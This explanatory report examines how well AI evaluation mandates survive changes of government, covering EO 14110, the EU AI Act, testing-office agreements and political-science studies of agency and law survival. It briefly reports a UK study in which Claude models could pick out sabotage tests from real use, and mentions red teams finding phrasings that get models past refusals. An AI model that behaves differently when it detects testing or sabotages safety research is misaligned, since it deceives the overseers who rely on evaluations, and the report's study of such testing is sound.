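# How durable AI evaluation mandates are across changes of government

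## What an evaluation mandate is and what it means for one to last

An evaluation mandate is any order, law, code, agreement or pledge that calls for testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some mandates legally bind developers, and many are voluntary. They mostly concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and mostly call for pre-deployment testing (testing before a developer releases a model to the public or customers).

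Governments began writing such mandates in 2023. Several of those governments have since lost power or changed policy, and some of their mandates have survived better than others. President Trump revoked the main American order, Executive Order 14110, on the day he took office in 2025. The European Union amended its AI Act under pressure to deregulate, but kept the Act's rules for frontier models. How well a mandate lasts depends partly on its legal form and, to a surprising degree, on how one defines lasting.

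### Measuring abilities and red-teaming

The simplest test of a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, lists multiple-choice questions, programming problems and office work in simulated settings among the common types. Safety benchmarks test for dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Testers can compare models because every model gets the same tasks. But a benchmark no longer separates models once many of them score near the top, and a fixed list of tasks cannot cover uses that its writers did not foresee.

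Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harm or fail, to find its weaknesses. A benchmark for biological weapons risk might consist of a few hundred laboratory questions, scored by the share of right answers. A red team might have a biologist spend days looking for a phrasing that gets the model past its refusals, and the result would be a list of weaknesses. A short list is weak evidence of safety because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, what a red team finds depends on its make-up, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the exercise. A mandate that requires "red-teaming" without specifying these therefore lets the developer decide how thorough to be.

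Programs now do some of the red-teaming. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that they find more vulnerabilities on standard benchmarks than human red-teamers do, faster and at lower cost. It also cautions that those benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few jurisdictions, so the advantage may not carry over to users elsewhere.

A government usually also wants to know how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, which researchers call uplift. If 30 of 100 novices complete a task with the model's help and 20 of 100 complete it with an ordinary web search, the uplift is ten percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include the second group. Without it, they do not measure uplift. This gap affects how companies release models. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards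 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that houses the federal testing office, published draft advice on benchmark tests in January 2026. That draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, conceded that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST followed it with a draft on uplift on 24 November 2026, when the first mandates were three years old. The second draft is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI", for super intelligence, is the agency's new term for AI.

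Testers examine how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Britain's testing office (the UK institute from here on) began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether models, including a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. When the researchers prompted the preview and an older Claude model to say whether a sample came from a test or from real use, both could pick out the sabotage tests. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can tell it is being tested.

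### Who tests, and which models

Developers test their own models, using both their own staff and outside experts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how one company works with such experts. Government offices also test models. The federal testing office, founded as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026. It often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). This access helps the office learn whether a model could fulfill a dangerous request that it would normally refuse.

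Independent evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through external interfaces. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses risks from developers' internal use of models, and that evaluators need the kind of access employees have to systems, staff and documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, proposing that outsiders verify companies' safety claims against non-public information. A mandate can therefore shrink if evaluators lose access, even when the number of tests stays the same.

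Someone also has to decide which models a mandate covers. Many rules use a compute threshold: an amount of calculation used in training, counted in operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. For the usual type of language model, engineers estimate the amount as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to

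6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the AI Act as adopted in 2024, and below the 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110. A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow, even if its wording doesn't change. But Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of training operations leaves out that computing, so a very capable model may fall below the threshold.

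### Five forms and how each one ends

Mandates come in five institutional forms, listed here from easiest to hardest to undo under formal procedure. This order is only a rough guide to what happens in practice.

A company pledge ends when the company withdraws it or stops keeping it. A new government cannot repeal a pledge, though it can stop caring whether companies keep it. The 2023 White House pledges were company pledges, as are most frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks are companies' published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

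Either party can leave an agreement with a government office if it is not legally binding, and the agreement can also expire. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives the UK institute priority technical access to the company's frontier models, but it is expressly voluntary and lasts 36 months. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is also expressly voluntary. The parties can also renegotiate an agreement. The federal testing office signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later reworked them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported. An agreement may therefore outlast a government but with different terms.

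An executive order is a president's written directive. It has the force of law, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes a rule that changed with each change of party. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Donald Trump rescinded 78 of Joe Biden's orders within hours of his inauguration, according to *5 Facts About Executive Orders That May Surprise You*, a briefing by the law firm Woods Rogers. Congress and the courts can also void an order. Testing offices often rest on similar executive decisions. A decision by the Secretary of Commerce was enough to re-establish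 the American one as CAISI. Codification here means writing such a body or duty into statute.

Rules made under a statute take longer to remove. To repeal a binding rule, a US agency must generally repeat the procedure it followed to make it, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and publishing a final version, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect. Opponents can then sue, and the agency has to give the court a reasoned explanation for changing course, as the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) sets out. Guidance documents lack these protections, and an agency can normally withdraw them without consulting anyone.

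Congress has two shortcuts for undoing or disabling an agency's rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can overturn a recent rule by simple majority in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law authorises it. Congress and successive presidents overturned 20 rules this way between 1996 and mid-2021. Trump signed 22 such resolutions in less than eleven months of his second term, according to Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act under the Trump administration*. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, which leaves the rule in force but unenforced. *Presidential Transitions* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, says this makes the rule's practical status "less clear".

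The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also rests on a statute, the AI Act, but it doesn't fit the ranking well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time, and *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a signatory may also sign some chapters and decline others. The code itself is therefore no firmer than a company pledge, but it is only a convenient way to show compliance, and a company that leaves it must still meet all the Act's requirements.

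To repeal a statute, a legislature has to pass another one. In the United States, that takes both houses, in practice usually including 60 of 100 senators, and then the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. In the EU, the Commission must propose the change, and the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, must agree on it. American state laws are also vulnerable to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Most opponents don't need outright repeal, since an amendment can delay a law's requirements. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission still planned to start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

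A mandate's legal form does not determine whether it binds developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for developers. The order requires federal agencies to run the scheme but lets companies stay out.

### Five points of durability

Durability is how much of a mandate remains after a political reversal. This report assesses it on five points: legal force, testing activity, coverage, publication of results, and consequences for non-compliance. All five are needed because a reversal can end some and leave others. Suppose a government decrees that every developer above a compute threshold must hand new models to a testing office before release, then loses an election. The new government revokes the decree but keeps the office and invites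 developers to sign voluntary agreements. The mandate has then lost its legal force, but testing could continue.

| Point | What to look at | Before the election | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Whether developers must comply | Binding decree | Voluntary agreements |
| Testing activity | How many models testers examine, and how closely | 9 models a year | 12 models a year |
| Coverage | Which developers, models and dangers | All six developers above the threshold | The four that signed |
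| Publication of results | What outsiders can read | A summary of each test | Nothing |
| Consequences | What follows a refusal | A fine | Nothing |

Whether the mandate survived depends on which of the five points is considered, since testing is up by a third but the legal duty is gone. Averaging the points into a score would hide that disagreement. The points also affect one another. Once the office stops publishing, its own count becomes the main evidence that it is testing at all. The real federal office reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but outsiders have little means of judging how thorough they were. The two developers that declined to sign may also be the ones whose models most need testing.

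### The reversals

A political reversal is a change of governing party, or a sitting government's turn against a policy it had kept or made. Six bear on evaluation mandates:

- European Union, 2024: the June elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and the Commission that took office on 1 December, under the same president, turned towards cutting regulation.
- Britain, 4 July 2024: Labour defeated the Conservatives, who had founded the UK institute.
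- United States, 20 January 2025: Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden.
- Canada, 14 March 2025: Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister. The Liberal Party stayed in power, so any reversal was one of policy.
- South Korea, 3 June 2025: Lee Jae-myung won the presidency for the opposition after the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon Suk Yeol.
- United States, May and June 2026: the Trump administration turned back towards pre-deployment testing, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier approach.

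Several kinds of evidence bear on which mandates lasted. Legal texts and official announcements establish what each government did and when. Political scientists have statistics on the survival of laws, orders and agencies in general, which cover many cases but few that resemble AI. Cross-country surveys compare capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks, among other things, whether a country has arrangements for pre-deployment assessment, but a voluntary scheme could meet that criterion as easily as a binding one. There are also audits that grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing test results and 50% for letting third parties replicate them, but these scores rate the written policy, and the company's conduct may be better or worse. The evidence specific to AI covers a handful of governments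 over about three years, and the EU's duties on frontier models became enforceable only in August 2026. Over the same years, models became much more capable, which gave governments of any party new reasons to want them tested. Six reversals are too few to separate that pressure cleanly from the effect of a mandate's legal form.

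## What studies of laws, orders and agencies predict

Political scientists have counted how often American laws, executive orders, agencies and spending programmes end, and since the 1980s they have argued about why some outlast the politicians who made them. None of the main studies is about AI, but they yield predictions specific enough to test.

### Binding one's successors

A group that wins power can design an agency as it likes, but whoever wins the next election will control it. Terry Moe, the political scientist who developed the argument, called this political uncertainty. He thought so many American agencies look badly designed because their creators were protecting them from the next government. De Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) describes the protective devices, which include laws that fix an agency's mandate and procedures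 in detail, professional staff who will defend their own autonomy, and a larger role for judges. Political scientists call this protection insulation. A rule that stops an opponent from redirecting an agency also stops the agency's creators from doing so. Politicians accept this constraint partly because, as Moe and the economist Murray Horn both argued, interest groups give less credit for a policy they expect to be short-lived.

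Insulation works only if the next government cannot easily remove it. Moe argued that American lawmaking makes removal hard because it has many veto points, stages at which someone can block a bill without holding a majority. A group that gets a law past all of them gains protection, since its opponents must later get a repeal past the same ones. Moe and Michael Caldwell saw that this fails in a parliamentary system where one party controls both legislature and government, because a new majority can repeal a law about as easily as the old one passed it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, summarises the point that politicians in such systems do better to deliver benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who receive them.

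Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that the House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one and still fail to agree on it, because each fears that another will change it afterwards. The president is the most likely to do so because he has the most direct control over agencies. Writing procedures into law makes the bargain believable. If an agency must publish its proposals and hear objections before it acts, nobody can quietly change the policy. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (2005), in *The Political Economy of Law*, include courts and future elected officials, as well as agencies, among the targets of such procedures.

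The evidence is weaker for a stronger version of the claim, that lawmakers can use procedure to favour the groups they mean to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays to physicians. The agency in charge responded more to the physicians who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Procedure may slow a decision without determining whom the decision favours, so a comment period on a testing rule could help developers who want the rule weakened.

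Lewis also points out a flaw in both theories. The elections that make insulation necessary can bring in a majority able to legislate it away. He therefore offers another reason why insulated agencies last. Congress is responsible for many terminations, and it tends to end agencies whose policies it dislikes. An agency that the president cannot easily steer stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end it. In 1938 Harry Truman, then a senator, wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the nation's waterways because "Transportation should be no political football". The commission lasted until 1995, when Congress abolished it and gave its remaining work to a new board inside the Department of Transportation.

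Governments can also remove an agency's insulation from political control. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in Sweden's executive administration between 1960 and 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to regain control that earlier governments had taken from them.

### When rivals leave each other's policies alone

Moe's account suggests that the less certain politicians are of keeping power, the more they will wreck each other's work. De Figueiredo modeled the idea formally and got the opposite result.

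In the model two parties compete for power over and over. The winner of each round puts its own programme in place and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A programme standing alone is worth 1 to its own party and 0 to the other. If both programmes stand, each party gets β, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round later is worth only δ times as much as the same payoff now. Suppose the parties have a truce, under which each spares the other's programme until the other breaks the truce, and after that scraps it at every chance. For a party that wins each round with probability p, keeping the truce is worth β/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 1 now and then 1 in every later round that the party wins, which comes to 1 + δp/(1 − δ). The truce holds if keeping it is worth at least as much to both parties:

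β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − p).

The party more likely to win has more reason to break the truce. With δ at 0.9 and even odds of winning, the truce holds only if β is at least 0.55. If one party wins 80% of the time, it will keep the truce only if β is at least 0.82. Closely matched parties therefore tolerate each other's programmes more readily, because each expects to need the same tolerance later. When de Figueiredo lets parties insulate a programme in exchange for a lower payoff, and one party is much stronger, only the weaker party does so.

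The value of β depends on the policy, and is high when stopping and restarting the policy does damage or when each side cares most about a different part of it. Stopping and restarting would plausibly damage a testing office, since its staff and methods take years to build and a government that shuts it may want it back. If so, a mandate with hardly any legal protection could still outlast the government that created it.

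### How a policy gains defenders

Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed American reforms that Congress passed for the general public over the objections of organised interests. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress closed the board that had set fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition, so little of the old system remained to return to. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it left the lobbyists and congressional committees as they were, and Congress added new breaks over the following years. On this view, a reform lasts if it changes who would lose from its reversal, a process political scientists call policy feedback.

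Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that laws are hard to repeal partly because they create groups that lobby to keep them, and because people resist losing a benefit more than they pushed to get it. Before the new Congress sat in January 2025, 18 House Republicans asked their own Speaker not to repeal clean-energy tax credits too hastily. Almost every Republican had voted against the law creating the credits, but companies in the 18 members' districts were receiving them.

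An executive order can set off the same process. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model, shows how a group too weak to get a law passed may rely on a friendly president to act alone. The group then grows stronger under the new policy, and opposition softens before the next president takes office.

Testing requirements are more exposed to repeal than social programmes. Ragusa observes that repealing a social programme tends to produce "concentrated costs and diffuse benefits", which is why politicians avoid it. Repealing a testing duty does the reverse, because a few developers save money at once while the public loses a protection whose benefits are hard to see, since they consist of accidents prevented. Such a duty would need to gain defenders after enactment. Plausible candidates are firms paid to run the tests, security agencies that use the results, and developers that already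 test and want their rivals to bear the same expense.

### Reading a hazard rate

Most statistics in this field are hazard rates, meaning the probability that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the yearly risk h is constant, the share remaining after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. The figures below illustrate this with two made-up risks.

| Yearly risk of repeal | Alive after 1 year | After 4 years | After 8 years |
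|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 2% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

Political risk is seldom constant from year to year. Suppose a mandate has a 1% risk of ending in an ordinary year and a 30% risk in the year a hostile president takes office. After eight years that include one such handover, its chance of still being in force is 0.70 × 0.99⁷, or about 65%. A constant annual risk of about 5% would give the same result, but it would hide that nearly all the risk fell in one year. The survival of a mandate that has never faced a change of government is therefore very little evidence of its durability.

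Studies that count only survivors can also overstate durability. An early study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 had ended, which helped spread the belief that agencies are immortal. But *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that this method misses every agency created after 1923 that ended before 1973.

### Agencies

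Lewis instead collected the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies and some other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. The article gives that share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis estimated the risk of an agency ending with a Cox model, which multiplies an agency's underlying risk by a factor for each circumstance and can handle agencies that still existed when the data ended.

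An agency's risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Together, these estimates imply that a statutory agency under a president of a different party faces about 0.84 times (1.67 × 0.5) the risk of an agency created by executive action under a president of the same party.

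A statutory basis does not cancel the effect of a complete change of party control. Lewis estimates that when the presidency and Congress both pass from one party to the other, an agency's hazard of termination rises by 236%, to 3.36 times its original level. Halving that for a statutory agency still leaves 1.68 times the original level. Lewis added the separate effects to get 236%, but effects multiply in a Cox model, so the estimates probably imply an even larger increase.

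These findings depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into another department. Agencies disappear completely less often than the totals suggest, because the government usually transfers an abolished agency's functions elsewhere.

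Britain shows a similar pattern, though it lacks the American veto points. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the survival of executive agencies, which carry out government work at some distance from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to terminate agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk, and the replacements performed no better. An ambitious new minister from the same party can also threaten an agency, so counting only elections would understate the risk.

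### Programmes and statutes

According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal spending programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that cuts, alterations and eliminations came faster after control of Congress changed parties. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said they estimated that a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At those rates, between 60% and 66% of programmes reach their tenth year unaltered.

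Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built a database of major repeals by Congress over more than 130 years and found that they come in bursts, when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. For example, after Republicans won both houses in 1994 for the first time in decades, they spent the next few years repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking, as well as the main cash benefit for poor families and the national speed limit. Unified party control of government is only a weak predictor of repeal in their data. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* reports from the same research that repeals become more likely as voters replace the members who passed the law, and less likely the further apart the House and Senate are.

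Ragusa also compared types of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills or new laws, after allowing for other features of the bills. One explanation is that a new law can be drafted to offer something to many members, whereas a repeal offers only one known result, a return to the situation before the law. The risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years and drops sharply after that.

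Agencies may not become safer with age in the same way. Daniel Carpenter, whose work Lewis reviews, found that the risk of termination did not fall steadily as federal bureaus aged. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis suggest that because ending an agency is expensive and irreversible, politicians may wait while they learn how well it works, and that some agencies survive their early years only because politicians have not yet reached a judgment.

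Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that a law's chance of later amendment also depends on whether different parties held the presidency and Congress when it was enacted, and on how far the House and Senate disagreed. Two statutes with equal legal force can therefore differ in how likely they are to be amended.

### Executive orders

Presidents can easily revoke executive orders, but they mostly leave old ones in place. They issued nearly 6,500 between 1937 and January 2021, and their successors have revoked only about a quarter. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, explains an order's lifespan by its fixed characteristics and by changes in the political environment. An order with policy content has had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the full presidential term after the one in which it was signed, and a change of party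 in the presidency adds 4 or 5 percentage points.

These reassuring averages come mostly from administrative orders that nobody opposed, so they are a poor guide to how durable a famous or disputed order will be. The revocations are a mixed group too, since a single order in 1986 cancelled more than 360 others, most of which had already served their purpose.

The effect of revoking an order also depends on what the order did. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the police did not get the equipment back. If an order requires companies to keep submitting information, the submissions can stop on the day it is revoked. Revocation does not undo work already completed under the order, such as writing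 test methods or publishing results.

### Surviving on paper

A law can remain in force and lose most of its effect. Haselswerdt (2014) notes in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that politicians may amend a programme, underfund it or cut off its money, and may also expand it beyond what its creators planned. Congress can let a programme lapse by not renewing it. An administration hostile to a law can leave it unenforced.

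The best-known example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Obama's health insurance law. Republicans campaigned against it for years, won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016, and failed to repeal it. They then reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero dollars. The requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute, so on the five points used here to judge durability, it kept its legal force but lost its consequences. Scheffler (2024) counts this kind of loss among the law's "ghosts", important provisions that Congress or the courts repealed or scaled back, in some cases before they took effect. Scheffler attributes the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that helped the law pass made it easier to dismantle.

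The same complication affects Ragusa's forecast for the Congress of 2025–26, which gave the Inflation Reduction Act, Joe Biden's climate and tax law, a good chance of surviving. The Act did survive, but in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of its clean-energy credits through a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. A count of repeals would record the Act as surviving and miss the loss to companies that had relied on those credits.

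The obstacles to repealing a statute also make it hard to improve. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, notes that Congress can now hardly amend some of the basic statutes of American government, and that political polarisation is making this worse. This is a drawback when regulating a fast-moving technology. If a statute fixes a compute threshold and developers then find ways to build dangerous models below it, even the law's supporters would struggle to update it.

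### The form or the support behind it

Statutory agencies outlast those created by executive action, but the reason may be broader support rather than the statute itself. Policies with broad support are more likely to become statutes, while a president whose proposal cannot pass Congress issues an order instead.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 100 policies have broad support and 100 have narrow support. Of the first group, 80 become statutes and 20 become orders; of the second, 20 become statutes and 80 become orders. Suppose also that legal form has no effect on survival, and that 90% of the broadly supported policies and 40% of the narrowly supported ones survive ten years. Then 80 of the 100 statutes survive (72 broad and 8 narrow), compared with 50 of the 100 orders (18 broad and 32 narrow). A researcher who compared only the forms would wrongly conclude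 that legislation adds 30 percentage points to a policy's chance of survival.

Lewis's comparison is better than that because it controls for party turnover, whether an agency had its own line in the budget, and whether its creators meant it to be temporary. But it doesn't measure how widely politicians supported each agency at its creation, and that support probably explains part of the halved risk.

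At any given level of public support, a policy is harder to repeal if it is set by law than by executive order, because the procedure is more demanding. In 2017, Republicans wanted to end the Affordable Care Act and controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, but they could not assemble the votes. If the same policy had rested on an order, the president could have revoked it with a signature. The order on union notices for federal contractors was repeatedly issued and revoked as the presidency changed parties, though public opinion on workplace posters is unlikely to have shifted each time.

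Selection can also make a simple comparison understate the effect of insulation. In de Figueiredo's model, the weaker party insulates its programmes, and in Lewis's account, Congress insulates an agency when it expects presidents to disagree with it. Insulated agencies would then face more hostility than most, yet they last significantly longer.

The reply is convincing up to a point. Legal form has its own effect, because the extra votes and procedures are real obstacles that politicians visibly fail to overcome. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Lewis's factor of two is a rough guide at best. A statute that passed by a bare majority is unlikely to be as well protected as the average statute.

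### Predictions for the five forms

None of these statistics cover company pledges, so the prediction for them rests on theory alone. No government can repeal the pledges, so they should formally survive a change of government. They should weaken when testing puts companies at a disadvantage to their rivals, and the timing should have little to do with elections. If several companies abandoned their pledges soon after a hostile government took office, that would suggest they had kept them because of government pressure.

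An agreement with a testing office lasts as long as both sides gain from it. The office costs little and gives any government information it would otherwise lack, so a new government should be more inclined to renegotiate than to cancel. Testing should continue, while coverage and publication shift towards what both the government and the companies are comfortable with. But the agreement also depends on the office surviving. By Lewis's estimates, an office that rests on an executive decision faces about twice the risk of termination of one established by statute. Codifying the office in law should remove some of that difference.

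An executive order that imposes continuing duties and that voters associate with one party is likely to be revoked within the first year of a president who opposes it. Its legal force and the consequences attached to it would probably end on the same day. The staff, methods and documents it produced should last longer, unless the new president removes them separately.

Rules made under a statute should last longer than orders because they take longer to repeal. A government that dislikes such a rule is more likely to weaken its enforcement than to repeal it. Well before any repeal, it can postpone the rule's deadlines, soften the guidance that explains it or underfund the office that enforces it. A voluntary code attached to a statute should last as long as signing it makes it easier to comply with the statute.

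These studies predict that testing statutes will be changed rather than repealed outright. All of them are less than ten years old, the age at which laws are most at risk, and none has the many beneficiaries that protect a pension scheme. Where many parties hold a veto, as in the European Union, changes should be small because every party must accept them. Delays and narrower coverage are the most likely. In Britain or Canada, where a single party can often control parliament, putting a mandate in statute should add less protection than it does in Washington. Federal law can also preempt an American state law, whatever happens in the state's own elections. The theory would be seriously undermined if governments repealed testing statutes outright but kept orders and voluntary agreements with the same content.

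## The American order of 2023 and what its revocation removed

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, 448 days later. The order required developers of the largest AI models to send the federal government reports that included their red-teaming results. The revocation ended this requirement. The order had also led to rules on how federal agencies test the AI they use. Trump's budget office rewrote those rules but kept the testing requirement.

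### What developers had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, fills 36 pages, many of them on other subjects such as privacy, jobs and health care. The rules for dangerous models are in section 4 and depend on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in section 3. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples given are helping non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such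 as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities. It gave the Department of Energy the same deadline to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. These companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and describe any steps they had taken to make the model safer. Owners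 of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Until NIST issued its guidance, developers had to submit the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four dangers: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and self-replication. Under this interim rule, a company that had run no such tests could truthfully report no results, so the order's requirement to report tests was clearer than any requirement to run them.

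Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to block a release, because it contained no licence requirement, approval step or waiting period. A company could report that its model helped novices make a pathogen and release the model the next day. The section set no penalty for failing to report, so any sanction had to come from the statute it relied on.

The definition turns on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. The order therefore used compute thresholds until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need

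10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days, to train a model up to the general threshold at full speed, and about a month at 40% of full speed. It would pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes.

### A defence statute used to collect test results

A president needs authority from Congress to impose a duty like this on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls.

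The choice of statute affected the case the Bureau of Industry and Security had to make. In its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Bureau argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It wanted red-team results partly because they would indicate what adversaries might do with the same technology. The Bureau's announcement called the information vital for ensuring that models meet "stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposed rule set no standards for models.

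The Act also forbids the government from publishing what companies submit, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Outsiders would not have seen the test results even if the order had lasted, so its revocation did not affect publication, one of the five points of durability.

### What Commerce did before January 2025

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so the reporting duty took effect at least once. On 11 September 2024, the Bureau proposed a rule to make the duty permanent.

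Under the proposal, a company would email the Bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a large cluster. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company would have to keep confirming that it had nothing new until seven quarters passed without relevant activity. The Bureau kept the general threshold but raised the network speed that defined a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the condition that the machines be in one building. It left biological models to a separate survey.

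The burden would have been small. The Bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced, and expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's work.

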